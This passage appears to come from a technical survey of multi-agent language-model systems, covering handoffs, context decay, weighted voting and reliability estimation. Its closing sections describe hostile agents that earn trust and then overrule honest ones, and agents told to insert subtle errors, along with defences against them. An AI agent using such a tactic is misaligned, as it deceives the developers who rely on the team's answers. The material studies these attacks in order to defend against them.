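The proofs favouring a single agent assume that it uses its context perfectly and can see everything the team can see. Splitting a task can help when either assumption fails badly. The first fails when an agent makes more mistakes as its context fills up, and the second fails when only some agents can access some evidence.

### Errors that grow with the context

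Anchan and Sen model a task as a chain of steps that must all succeed. If a step fails with probability $\varepsilon$, they call $g = -\log(1-\varepsilon)$ its loss. Losses add along the chain, and if they sum to $G$, the chance of completing the task is $e^{-G}$.

The task description has $c_0$ tokens and each step adds $k$ more, so a single agent has $c_0 + kt$ tokens in its context at step $t$. In the simplest kind of team, a new agent takes over after every step and starts from the task description and a summary of $s$ tokens. Each agent's context never exceeds $c_0 + s + k$ tokens, but each handoff adds a loss of $h$ because the summary leaves something out.

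Suppose the loss rises in a straight line with the length of the context, $g(c) = g_0 + \lambda c$. At step $t$, the single agent then loses $\lambda(k(t-1)-s)$ more than a new agent would. Summing this over steps 2 to $L$ and subtracting the $L-1$ handoffs gives the team's advantage:

$$D(L) = (L-1)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda k L - \lambda s - h\right)$$

Splitting wins when $D(L)$ is positive. The shortest task for which this happens has

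$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{2(h+\lambda s)}{\lambda k} \right\rfloor + 1$$

steps, or two steps if the formula gives less. Costly handoffs make $L^*$ larger, and errors that rise steeply with the context make it smaller.

Anchan and Sen's example is reconciling a ledger, one transaction per step. The task description takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. With $g_0 = 0.002$ and $\lambda = 5 \times 10^{-6}$, a single agent fails on about 1% of first transactions, 5% of 22nd transactions and 19% of 100th transactions. If a handoff adds $h = 0.02$, about a 2% chance of failure, then $2(0.02 + 0.0015)/0.002 = 21.5$, so splitting is better from 22 transactions onward. With $h = 0.05$, it is better from 52 onward. Anchan and Sen chose these numbers to be plausible and did not measure them.

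A handoff after every transaction is wasteful, because the team pays the full cost of a handoff to spare one agent one step in a long context. In this model, the best share of a long task for each agent is about $\sqrt{2h/(\lambda k)}$ steps, or 4.5 here. The same parameters give the following chances of reconciling the whole ledger without a mistake:

| Transactions | One agent | New agent after every transaction | New agent after every five |
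|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0% | 5% | 16% |

With five transactions per agent, splitting begins to win at eight transactions instead of 22.

If errors don't depend on the length of the context, $\lambda$ is zero and handoffs only add loss, however long the task. The proofs in favor of a single agent describe this case. If the error rate rises with context length and then levels off, splitting is still better on long enough tasks, provided that a new agent avoids more loss over its whole share of the work than one handoff adds.

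Whether a longer context causes more errors can depend on what counts as an error. Anchan and Sen tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, on arithmetic problems preceded by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The model got the number wrong in 5.5% of cases with no extra text and 6.0% with the most. The instructions at the top of the context also asked for a final line in a fixed format, and the share of replies without that line rose from 0% to 25.5%. Nearly all of those replies contained the right number. Anchan and Sen expect that repeating the instruction next to the question would help, which is much easier than building a multi-agent system.

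### A test of the prediction

Anchan and Sen then tested whether measurements of the two costs could predict which design would do better on real ledgers. They ran gpt-oss-20b either as a single agent in one growing conversation or as a chain of agents that handled five transactions each. At each handoff, the outgoing agent wrote a note with the balance, the open holds and the amounts of the last twelve transactions. Each ledger started with a balance of 50,000. Some transactions reversed or released an earlier one and gave only its ID, so the agent had to find the amount earlier in its context or in a handoff note.

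The single agent failed on 2.7% of transactions when its context held fewer than 2,000 tokens and on 71% when it held more than 36,000. To measure the handoff loss, Anchan and Sen had an agent process twelve transactions and then run the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. The agent made fewer mistakes when working from the note, because the old conversation was longer. The handoff loss is the difference in mistakes that remains after correcting for length.

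These measurements put the crossover at ten transactions. Anchan and Sen ran both designs on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths:

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Team, predicted | Team, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

A ledger counts as a success here if every transaction other than a percentage fee changed the balance by the right amount and every note passed the balance on unchanged. The team succeeded more often than the single agent at all three lengths, and every observed success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction. The team also reached the exact final balance more often. For example, it did so on 64 of the 20-transaction ledgers, compared with 49 for the single agent.

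The result is encouraging, but it covers only one small model and one task, keeping a ledger's balance, which a short program could do without mistakes. The shortest ledgers had 20 transactions, so the runs didn't test the crossover directly, and its uncertainty interval is 6 to 27. The handoff loss was too small to distinguish from zero. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of their analysis after all the runs were complete, so the close match is less impressive than it would be for a prediction fixed in advance.

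The team and the single agent had equal budgets per transaction, but the team's notes didn't count toward its budget. At 20 transactions, the team wrote twice as many tokens as the single agent, which might have narrowed the gap if it had been allowed as many. At 100 transactions, both wrote about the same amount, and the single agent read ten times as much as the team because it reread its growing context at every step. The team's advantage on the longest ledgers therefore can't come from extra computation.

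### One agent with a clean context

A single agent could do what this team did by writing a note after every five transactions, clearing its context and continuing from the note. The model would receive the same text at every step, so the success rate would be the same.

Anchan and Sen argue that tasks with several independent branches, such as reconciling the ledgers of several companies, benefit from a clean context for each branch. If one agent works through $W$ branches of $L$ steps in one context, the excess loss grows like $\frac{1}{2}\lambda k (WL)^2$, so doubling the number of branches roughly quadruples it. If each branch starts with a clean context, the loss grows only in proportion to the number of branches. Accuracy is the same whether many agents take one branch each or one agent clears its context between branches.

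Context decay is therefore a reason to keep contexts short, which a developer can do with one agent or several. Separate agents still help if the branches can run at the same time or need different models or tools. MAKER started a new context for every move of its million-step puzzle. It needed several agents at each step for the vote, but a single agent could also have used short contexts.

### Evidence that only some agents have

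Clearing the context doesn't help an agent that never had the evidence. Let $X_{\text{shared}}$ be what every agent receives, $X_1, \ldots, X_K$ what each agent alone receives, $\mathcal{H}$ the record of all their messages, and $Y$ the correct answer. *PACE* proves that

$$I(Y; X_1, \ldots, X_K \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0 \;\Longrightarrow\; I(Y; \mathcal{H} \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0$$

If the agents' private evidence adds no information about the answer beyond what they all already know, discussion can't add any either. This proof, like Tran and Kiela's, uses the data processing inequality. The clearest case is again a team whose members all read the same prompt.

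The condition is about all the private evidence taken together. Suppose three agents each see one toss of a fair coin, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd (*PACE*'s example of the exclusive-or of three bits). Knowing one or two of the tosses doesn't help, because the remaining tosses are equally likely to make the number odd or even. But all three tosses determine the answer, so together they carry one bit of information about it.

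If a developer measured each agent's evidence separately, all three agents would look useless. Credit based on the team's result avoids this mistake. The full team is always right, while any smaller group can only guess and is right half the time, so each agent's difference reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The Shapley value splits the 0.5 gain equally, giving each agent about 0.17.

A single agent that saw all three tosses would do as well as the team. Divided information therefore favours a team only when no agent is allowed to read everything, as with the two companies' private records. Even then, each agent has to mention what it knows, and the others have to recognise that it matters.

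*PACE* tests this with Hidden Profile, a task in which each agent gets a different part of the evidence and the team chooses among four answers. Debate did better than a group of independent samples with a smaller budget, but worse than guessing and worse than a debate in which the experimenter replaced the messages with unrelated ones. The task is named after a social psychology design in which the shared facts favour a wrong option, and members can identify the right one only by pooling what each of them alone knows. If the agents mostly repeated the shared facts, that would explain a score below chance. The experiment used a single open model, and stronger models may pool evidence better, but it shows that giving agents different information doesn't guarantee they will use it.

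### Gains and losses across kinds of task

Developers rarely know how steeply their model's errors rise or how much is lost in handoffs, so a rule based on the type of task would be useful. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) looked for one by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents work separately. In centralised teams an orchestrator directs them, in decentralised teams they exchange messages directly, and hybrid teams combine an orchestrator with direct messages. All the designs had the same maximum number of iterations, which *PACE* counts as an approximate match of budgets.

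The results ranged from 80.8% better than the single agent on financial questions that divide into parts to 70.0% worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the ones before. These are relative changes, so a rise from 20% to 36% would count as an 80% gain. The pattern fits Anchan and Sen's model, since separate parts of a financial analysis need few handoffs, whereas each new agent in a sequential plan has to know what the earlier steps did. Kim and colleagues also found that tasks with many tools appeared to suffer from coordination overhead, and that errors spread more in teams where no central agent checked the work.

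They fitted a statistical model to these results, and in it adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) explains how the threshold follows from two of the fitted coefficients. If $P$ is the single agent's success rate on a standardised scale, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P$$

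This is zero at $P = 0.17$, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45% on the ordinary scale. We should expect some effect like this, because a team has less room to improve on an agent that is already good.

The 45% threshold is unreliable for any particular task, though. Anchan and Sen report that the fitted model explains 37% of the variance in cross-validation, when tested on data left out of the fitting. In their own test, the single agent succeeded on 50% of the 20-transaction ledgers, and splitting the task still raised this to 69%. On the share-price problems of Jwalapuram and colleagues, the expert-designed team improved on a GPT-5 baseline of 57% but hardly helped GPT-4o, whose baseline was far below 45%. The structure of the task and the language model's skill at the individual parts evidently matter at least as much as the baseline.

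### When the same questions come in bundles

*Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied task structure in a more controlled way, by keeping the questions the same and changing how many an agent had to handle at once. The questions were about slide presentations, and the model was GPT-5 mini. On the original questions, a single agent was 12 points more accurate than a team that a language model had designed for the task, and the team cost nearly eight times as much. Guo and colleagues then bundled five questions into one task, each with its own slides, and added four sets of slides that answered none of them. The agents had to work out which slides belonged to which question. The single agent's accuracy fell sharply, and the team overtook it when both had the same budget.

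The reversal suggests that some comparisons on short questions underrate teams. But the five questions are independent, so a single agent could handle them as separate branches, with a clean context for each. Guo and colleagues didn't test such an agent. Because the budgets were matched, the team's win can't be explained by extra compute.

On a larger set of bundled tasks, they also compared different ways to split the work. One was a simple greedy method. Another breaks a task into its smallest pieces, estimates how well each available agent could do each piece, and merges pieces when this lowers the estimated cost. The cost of a proposed team is

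$$R + \beta L + \gamma A$$

where $R$ measures the risk that some part fails, $L$ is the time along the longest chain of dependent parts, $A$ is the number of new agents that the method has to create, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much time and new agents count. Smaller parts are easier, but there are more of them to fail. With the model Qwen3.5-9B, the average scores were:

| Design | Accuracy |
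|---|---|
| Single agent | 17.4% |
| Team with a greedy split | 15.5% |
| Team with a cost-based split | 22.2% |
| The same, with faults corrected during the run | 23.8% |
| The same, with records of each agent's past work | 25.1% |

The greedy split did worse than no split. Choosing a better split added 6.7 points, about four times the gain from correcting faults. To find those faults, the method specifies in advance what each part needs as input and should produce as output. If the input doesn't meet its conditions, the method treats the split as the cause and divides that part again. If only the output fails, it gives the part to another agent. This requires no estimate of how much each agent contributed to the final answer.

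All six models in the study scored higher with the full method than as a single agent. The strongest, GPT-5.6-luna, rose from 42.0% to 49.4%. But a single agent with a better choice of tools might have closed part of the gap. On the mathematics tasks, GPT-5.6-luna scored 58.2% as a single agent with the whole collection of tools and skills, lower than the 66.7% it scored with no tools. With the full method, it scored 74.3%.

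### Finishing more often and finishing sooner

A team can also score higher because more of its runs produce a usable result. *ST-Bench* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 data-analysis tasks from published studies of rivers, crops and wetland methane. It compared GPT-5 answering in one turn with ten configurations of automatically designed teams that also ran on GPT-5. The score multiplies how often a system produces realistic numbers by how often those numbers meet the scientific criteria for the task. The single agent scored 11.0 out of 100, and nine of the ten configurations beat it. The best scored 32.0 but took about 4.5 times as long as the single agent. Another scored 29.4 and took 1.85 times as long.

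When a run did produce realistic numbers, the strongest teams met about the same share of the criteria as the single agent, typically between 50% and 58%. The teams scored higher mostly because more of their runs produced realistic numbers. A program can check for realistic numbers, so the single agent could try again whenever its output lacks them. If its realistic outputs met 54% of the criteria, its score of 11 implies that about one run in five produced them. With four independent attempts, the chance of at least one realistic output would rise to about 60%, and the score to about 32, the same as the best team's. The real gain would be smaller because some tasks are harder than others, so the attempts wouldn't be fully independent. Even so, the comparison with one attempt gives no reason to prefer a team over retries. Most of the team designs, unlike the single agent, had also been tuned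 on training examples of the same tasks.

Speed is the advantage that is hardest for a single agent to match, but it depends on how the orchestrator divides the work. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave 400 tasks to orchestrators that had to create and direct their own subagents. It measured how many subagents worked at once on average and how much time this saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved more time with slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most with a moderate number. This happens because parallel work takes as long as its slowest subagent. If nine subagents need one minute each and a tenth needs ten minutes, running them in parallel takes ten minutes instead of 19. Dividing the same work equally among all ten would reduce that to less than two minutes.

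The accuracy results in *SwarmBench* are harder to interpret because most of the single agents ran on weaker models than the orchestrators. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in both roles. It averaged 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 alone, but as an orchestrator it could assign subtasks to other models, which may explain some of the gain. It scored lower as an orchestrator (34.3) than alone (40.1) on downloading a list of about eleven files, one of the tasks that seem easiest to split.

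Gao and colleagues also tested a framework that runs subagents one at a time, with the same orchestrator model, GPT-5.4. On a web search task that required filling in a large table, it scored 38.6 and the parallel team scored 38.7. The parallel team scored 12.8 points higher on tasks that involved reading many documents and 4.6 points higher on tasks that involved writing a long survey. The frameworks also differ in other ways, so it isn't clear that running subagents in parallel caused these differences. For the search task, at least, the main benefit of parallel subagents seems to be speed.

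### Which of these teams need individual credit

The agents in the ledger test are identical copies that do the same job, so the developer has to choose how many transactions each should handle and what the notes should contain. As in the invoice example, the developer should also check each agent's work against what it received, because a wrong result may come from a wrong input. In the team, the failure rate on percentage fees rose from 7% in the first ten transactions to 72% after the fiftieth, but the later agents were mostly calculating the right percentage of a wrong balance. When the balance before the fee was right, agents got only 5 of 91 early fees and 3 of 55 late fees wrong.

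Bundled questions don't require credit assignment either, because each question has its own score. If each question goes to one agent, a developer can judge that agent by whether its answer is right. For the *ST-Bench* tasks, a developer can first identify the runs that produce no realistic numbers and find the step where those runs stop.

When agents hold different evidence, as in Hidden Profile, and their debate fails, the developer can't tell from the final answer whether the agent with the decisive fact left it out or the others ignored it. In effect, *PACE* measured a difference reward for the whole discussion by comparing it with irrelevant messages, and the reward was negative. To find out whose messages did the harm, the developer would have to replace one agent's messages at a time and rerun the rest of the debate.

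A similar problem arises when an orchestrator assembles a report from many subagents' work. In *SwarmBench*, a language model judge scored orchestrators lower on combining results than on dividing or delegating tasks. If an orchestrator leaves a subagent's good finding out of the report, removing that subagent doesn't change the report, so the subagent's difference reward is zero. Training on that reward would discourage the subagent's good work when the orchestrator is what needs to improve. The developer therefore needs to assign credit to the orchestrator's choices as well as the subagents' findings.

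An easier way to assign credit is to record how well each model or agent has done on each type of work. Gao and colleagues gave orchestrators such records along with two other kinds of advice from past runs. Removing the records lowered GPT-5.4's average score on four tasks by 2.5 points, more than removing either of the other two. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, records of successes helped, but adding failures to the records that agents carried over from earlier runs reduced Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy to 21.5%, below the 23.8% it reached with no records. Guo and colleagues suggest that a success shows what an agent can do, while a failure shows only where it once fell short. Some failures may also have been attributed to the wrong agent, for example when the cause was bad input from an earlier part of the system.

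## When agents differ in reliability

A simple form of credit assignment uses records of past work to give more weight in a vote to agents that have been right more often. Weighted voting beats both an equal vote and the best agent alone for some teams, but for many others one of those simpler rules does just as well and needs less measurement.

### The optimal weights

Suppose several agents answer a yes-or-no question. Agent $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ whichever answer is correct, the two answers are equally likely beforehand, and the agents' mistakes are independent. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), whose result *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) restates, and Shapley and Grofman (1984) showed that no rule for combining the votes is more accurate than giving each agent the weight

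$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and choosing the answer with the larger total.

The weights follow from Bayes' rule. A "yes" from an agent with reliability 0.9 multiplies the odds of yes by 0.9/0.1 = 9, while a "yes" from an agent with reliability 0.6 multiplies them by 1.5. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition.

Suppose three agents have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. In an equal vote, the two weaker agents can overrule the best one, and the majority is right 79.2% of the time. But when both disagree with the best agent, it is still four times as likely to be right as they are, because its vote carries odds of 9 to 1 and theirs combine to only 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1. Under the optimal weights, about 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, the best agent always decides the outcome, and the group is right 90% of the time. It would take six of the weaker agents, all in agreement, to overrule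 the best one.

With reliabilities of 0.75, 0.7 and 0.7, the weights are about 1.10, 0.85 and 0.85. Any two agents outweigh the third, so the optimal rule is an equal vote. It is right 80.5% of the time, compared with 75% for the best agent alone.

If all three agents do better than chance, the optimal rule is always one of these two. In larger teams, weighting can produce other rules. Suppose two agents have a reliability of 0.8 and three have 0.6. Under the optimal weights, the two stronger agents decide whenever they agree, and the majority of the other three decides when the two disagree.

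| Reliabilities | Best agent alone | Equal vote | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 90% | 79.2% | 90% |
| 0.75, 0.7, 0.7 | 75% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 80% | 81.5% | 84.7% |

So weights matter when agents differ in reliability but no agent is so much better than the others that it is enough on its own. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) shows that for independent judges that are all slightly better than chance, weighting improves a standard bound on the vote's error in proportion to the variance of their reliabilities. Halving the differences in reliability therefore cuts the improvement to about a quarter.

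Agreement is stronger evidence when a question has more than two options, because independent mistakes seldom coincide. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) derives the optimal weight for $K$ options, $\log\big((K-1)p_i/(1-p_i)\big)$. With six options, two agreeing agents with accuracy 0.6 outweigh one with accuracy 0.9. The formula assumes that each wrong option is equally likely, which Ai and colleagues ensure by shuffling the options. But shuffling doesn't stop two models from choosing the same tempting wrong answer.

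### What it costs to measure reliability

To tell apart two agents with reliabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, a developer needs about

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

labelled tasks per agent. This gives a two-sided test at the 5% level an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Telling 0.70 from 0.75 takes about 1,250 tasks per agent, while telling 0.6 from 0.9 takes about 29.

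The differences in reliability that take many labels to measure often matter least. In the team with reliabilities of 0.75, 0.7 and 0.7, knowing the exact values wouldn't change any decisions. Testing two agents on the same tasks can also reduce the number of labels needed to compare them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, about 625 shared tasks are enough to distinguish a reliability of 0.70 from one of 0.75, although the same correlation makes a vote between them less useful.

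Weighting votes by noisy estimates of reliability can be less accurate than weighting them equally. Three independent agents, each with a reliability of 0.7, reach 78.4% accuracy with an equal vote. After only 20 labelled tasks, the standard error of each agent's estimate is about 0.10, so the estimates could easily be 0.85, 0.65 and 0.65. Under the formula for the weights, the first agent would then always outvote the other two, and accuracy would drop to 70%.

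### Estimating reliability without labels

Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates reliability from the raters' answers alone. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes it for language models that classify texts. Each rater has a table of error rates, which shows how likely the rater is to give each answer, for each possible correct answer. The method starts from a guess at the correct answers, such as the majority answer to each question. It uses the current error rates to calculate how likely each answer is to be correct, then uses those probabilities in place of known correct answers to re-estimate the error rates. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

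As with Weaver's verifiers, rates of agreement between pairs of agents can reveal how reliable each one is. Let $c_{ij}$ be the share of yes-or-no questions on which agents $i$ and $j$ agree, minus the share on which they disagree. If each agent is equally reliable on both answers and errors are independent, then

$$c_{ij} = (2p_i-1)(2p_j-1), \qquad 2p_1-1 = \sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}}$$

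In the team with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the best agent agrees with each of the others on 58% of questions, and they agree with each other on 52%. This makes $c_{12}$ and $c_{13}$ equal to 0.16 and $c_{23}$ equal to 0.04. The square root $\sqrt{c_{12}c_{13}/c_{23}}$ is therefore 0.8, which gives the correct reliability of 0.9 for the best agent. The developer needs no labels but may need thousands of questions to distinguish 52% agreement from the 50% that guessing would produce.

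Two agents are too few to estimate reliability from agreement alone, because there is only one agreement rate and two unknown reliabilities. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied this method to two language-model classifiers, with 400 human labels as a reference. *ExeCRE* (2026) uses it to rate candidate programs by running them on the same inputs and recording whether their outputs are consistent.

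Correlated errors can reverse the ranking. Suppose the two agents with reliability 0.6 are near-copies that agree on 90% of questions, so $c_{23}$ is 0.8 instead of 0.04. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.59 for the best agent and 0.95 for each near-copy. A vote weighted by these estimates follows the near-copies whenever they agree and is right 64% of the time, while the best agent alone is right 90% of the time.

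*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption that models' errors are independent, because language models share training text, benchmarks and alignment procedures, and their errors can depend on each other in any way. Without that assumption, the models' answers only put bounds on their error rates. A few hundred labels are therefore a valuable check even for a developer who relies mainly on agreement between models.

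### Weighted votes in practice

Ai and colleagues tested weights that they estimated from agreement, without labels. Their main test used GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4.

| Task | Equal vote | Weighted vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which response people prefer | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Predicting who will leave a maternal health programme | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

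The weighted vote beat the equal vote on all three tasks, but by at most 1.5 points. It beat the best single model by about half a point on two tasks and did worse on the third, even though it needed four models' answers to every question. Ai and colleagues don't consider the best model a fair comparison because identifying it requires labels. But a developer who trusts the estimated reliabilities enough to set weights could also use them to choose one model.

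The gains were larger when the models differed more. Across 16 combinations of stronger and weaker models on each task, weighting beat the equal vote by 0.5 to 14.2 points. Even with weights, voting with all eight models was less accurate than voting with only the four strong ones, and on MMLU accuracy fell from 90.4% to about 88.5%. Extra votes can't lower accuracy when the weights are optimal, so either the estimated reliabilities or the assumption of independence must have been wrong.

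Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, studied which models to include. They had 12 models judge whether proposed answers to medical questions were true. Errors had a correlation of 0.7 to 0.8 within a developer's family of models and 0.4 to 0.5 across families. If errors were independent, the best team of five would simply be the five most accurate models, but that choice gave four places to OpenAI models. Turkmen and colleagues instead add one model at a time, choosing the one that provides the most new information about the right answer:

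$$\Delta(j \mid S) = I(Y; X_j \mid X_S)$$

Here $Y$ is the right answer, $X_j$ is the candidate's answer, and $X_S$ are the answers of the models already on the team. This resembles a difference reward, because a model gets credit only for what the others don't supply.

The resulting team of five had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The best model, GPT-5-chat, had an error rate of about 16.9% by itself, so adding the other four reduced it by only about 0.6 percentage points. A method that mainly avoided redundancy did worse, levelling off at around 17.3%, because it chose weak models for variety.

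Accounting for correlations also requires many labels. Turkmen and colleagues estimate the right answer separately for each pattern of votes, and $k$ models can produce $2^k$ patterns. With 13 models, there are 8,192 possible patterns, but they had only 8,000 labelled MMLU statements to learn from. The error rate was 14.1% with six models and 17.1% with all 13, compared with about 15% for GPT-4.1 alone.

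### Mixed models, identical models and routing

A mixture of agents can combine answers that can't be put to a vote, such as reports. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, asked whether those answers should come from different models. On a test of following instructions, the strongest of six models won 53.1% of comparisons with a reference answer on its own. Combining one answer from each of the six models raised the win rate to 59.1%, while combining six answers from the strongest model instead raised it to 65.7%.

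They then varied the mix over more than 70 settings per benchmark and measured both the average accuracy of the answers and their diversity. Both helped, but a typical change in accuracy had a larger effect than a typical change in diversity, about three times as large on a test of reasoning about code. Adding a different model therefore helps mainly when it is about as good as the current one. Once 30 answers from Qwen2 7B had been combined, adding an equally accurate Llama model raised the score by around 2%, while adding a model that was 5% worse lowered it by more than 1.5%.

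*Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) reports better results for mixing models. In one test, the best model alone scored 78.6%, an equal mixture of all eight models scored 75.7%, and a chosen mixture of two scored 81.2%. In another, the best model scored 38.0%, an equal mixture of seven scored 44.1%, and a chosen mixture scored 49.8%. A mixture can therefore clearly beat the best single model, but it's hard to know which mixture will without trying several on labelled tasks.

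*Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes combining answers from routing, which sends each question to the model that suits it best. Li, Lin and colleagues' data show how strong routing can be. They used a general model, a coding model and a mathematics model, each the best of the three on one benchmark:

| Design | Average over three benchmarks |
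|---|---|
| Best single model throughout | 54.7% |
| Six answers from that model, combined | 59.7% |
| Best of 13 mixtures of six answers | 60.0% |
| One answer from the best model for each benchmark | 61.7% |
| Six answers from the best model for each benchmark, combined | 63.8% |

Perfect routing with a single call beats the best mixture, which needs seven calls, but it requires knowing which benchmark each question comes from. A real router has to infer this and will make mistakes. If it sent a fifth of the questions to one of the other two models at random, the single-answer design would average about 59.0%, below the best mixture. The models are also from 2024, and specialists may have less of an advantage over a current general model.

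### Delegation among copies of one model

Samples from one model have the same reliability on average, but some may be more trustworthy on a particular question, so an equal vote may not be the best way to combine them. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), Sakai, Song and Larson drew 128 answers per question from the small model Qwen3 1.7B and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer. A group whose members mostly agree keeps most of its vote, and a divided group passes more of its vote to groups with similar reasoning. Those groups may pass it on again, until all of it has been assigned to an answer.

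To see when this overturns a majority, suppose $k$ of the $n$ groups favour answer A and $m$ favour answer B. Let $r$ be the ratio of the vote that a typical group on one side passes on to the vote it keeps, and $\lambda$ the share of the passed-on vote that crosses to the other side. The minority wins if

$$n\,(r_A\lambda_A - r_B\lambda_B) > k - m$$

On one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer for unrelated reasons and six chose the right one for similar reasons. The left-hand side of the condition was 16 × (2.49 × 0.534 − 2.06 × 0.481), or about 5.4. This exceeded the majority's lead of four, and the right answer won. The condition can also favor a wrong answer, when the model is more consistent about it than about the right one.

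On 12,032 questions, delegation scored 42.2% and an equal vote of the groups scored 40.7%. The difference is too large to be chance, but the equal vote is a weak baseline. It counts ties as errors and treats a unanimous group of eight the same as one that split five to three. Counting all 128 answers would capture some of that difference in agreement without delegation. Delegation also needs an embedding model to convert the reasoning into numbers for comparison. The one in the experiment has 8 billion parameters, several times as many as the model that answers the questions.

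Sakai and colleagues also tried giving more of the passed-on vote to groups with better quality scores. None of the 25 combinations they tested beat similarity alone, and 11 did significantly worse. Asking the model to rate how likely its answers were to be correct didn't help either. The quarter of groups with the highest stated confidence was right 32.1% of the time, below the overall rate of 35.4%. The quarter with the most internal agreement was right about 59% of the time.

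### Faulty and hostile agents

An agent that is always wrong on yes-or-no questions is harmless if the developer knows it, because the optimal weight is negative and reverses its votes. An agent that earns trust and then abuses it is more dangerous. Suppose three agents have been right 90% of the time and seven have been right 70% of the time. The optimal weights total 6.6 for the three and 5.9 for the seven, so an attacker who controls the three can overrule the other seven, although the three would lose an equal vote by seven to three.

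When hostile agents are in the majority and give the same wrong answers, agreement makes them look reliable, so the developer needs evidence from outside the team. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, use a judge model. After each question the judge scores the team's answer with a reward $r$ between −1 and 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed. An agent's credibility then changes from $C$ to

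$$C\,(1+\eta \cdot \text{contribution} \cdot r)$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a contribution of 0.4, a good answer raises credibility from 0.50 to 0.52, and a bad one lowers it to 0.48. When agents work separately, the contribution can be a Shapley value. When they exchange messages, every smaller team would have to hold its own discussion, so the judge estimates contributions from the transcript.

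In teams of five small models, three of which were instructed to introduce subtle errors, credibility scores usually helped. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 65% to 75.5% compared with the same coordinator without the scores. But a simple majority vote did even better on these problems, because some hostile agents switched to the right answer during the discussion and the judge, GPT-4o mini, sometimes misjudged contributions. Replacing that judge with a 3-billion-parameter model cut Qwen's accuracy by 54%. On 50 coding problems, a single honest agent solved 32% before any discussion, while the team with credibility scores solved at most 16%.

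The scores also require two judge calls per round. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if a strong judge is available, giving it the task directly might work better. Weighting agents in proportion to their credibility could be another weakness. If credibility equalled reliability, agents with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 would have weights in those proportions, and the two weaker agents could together outvote the best one. The optimal weight for the best agent is more than five times the weight of each weaker agent.

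*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for handling agents that build a good reputation and then attack. The system adjusts an agent's past record according to its current answer, using agreement with other agents, a small verifier and a detector of suspicious behaviour. It also limits the total weight of agents that run on the same model, which guards against the near-copies in the earlier example. The tests used teams of ten agents, three of them hostile, on 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks. The comparison included four older reputation systems, one of which keeps a running estimate of how often each agent does well.

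On competition mathematics, MiniRep scored 62.0% under attack, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative. Without attackers, it scored 66.8%, compared with 59.3% for the best alternative, an equal vote. On programming, it led by only 0.2 points under attack and trailed an equal vote by 1.8 points without attackers. Against agents that first built a reputation, it won five of eight programming comparisons, by one to three tasks out of 100, and tied two.

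None of the older reputation systems beat an equal vote on mathematics or programming when all the agents were honest. MiniRep's gain may therefore come more from checking current answers than from remembering past ones, but the experiments don't separate the two. Methods that rely on agents' own confidence have a more basic problem. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) points out that one such method implicitly assumes that faulty agents report their confidence honestly.

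### When reliability changes

A single reliability score can hide large differences between topics. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time on mathematics and 60% on law, and another has the opposite strengths. On equal numbers of questions from each subject, both average 75%, so weighting them by overall accuracy would treat them as equals. Sending each question to the agent that is stronger in that subject would give the right answer 90% of the time. Zhang, Liu and colleagues had to rank their models separately for each benchmark because the order changed from one benchmark to another.

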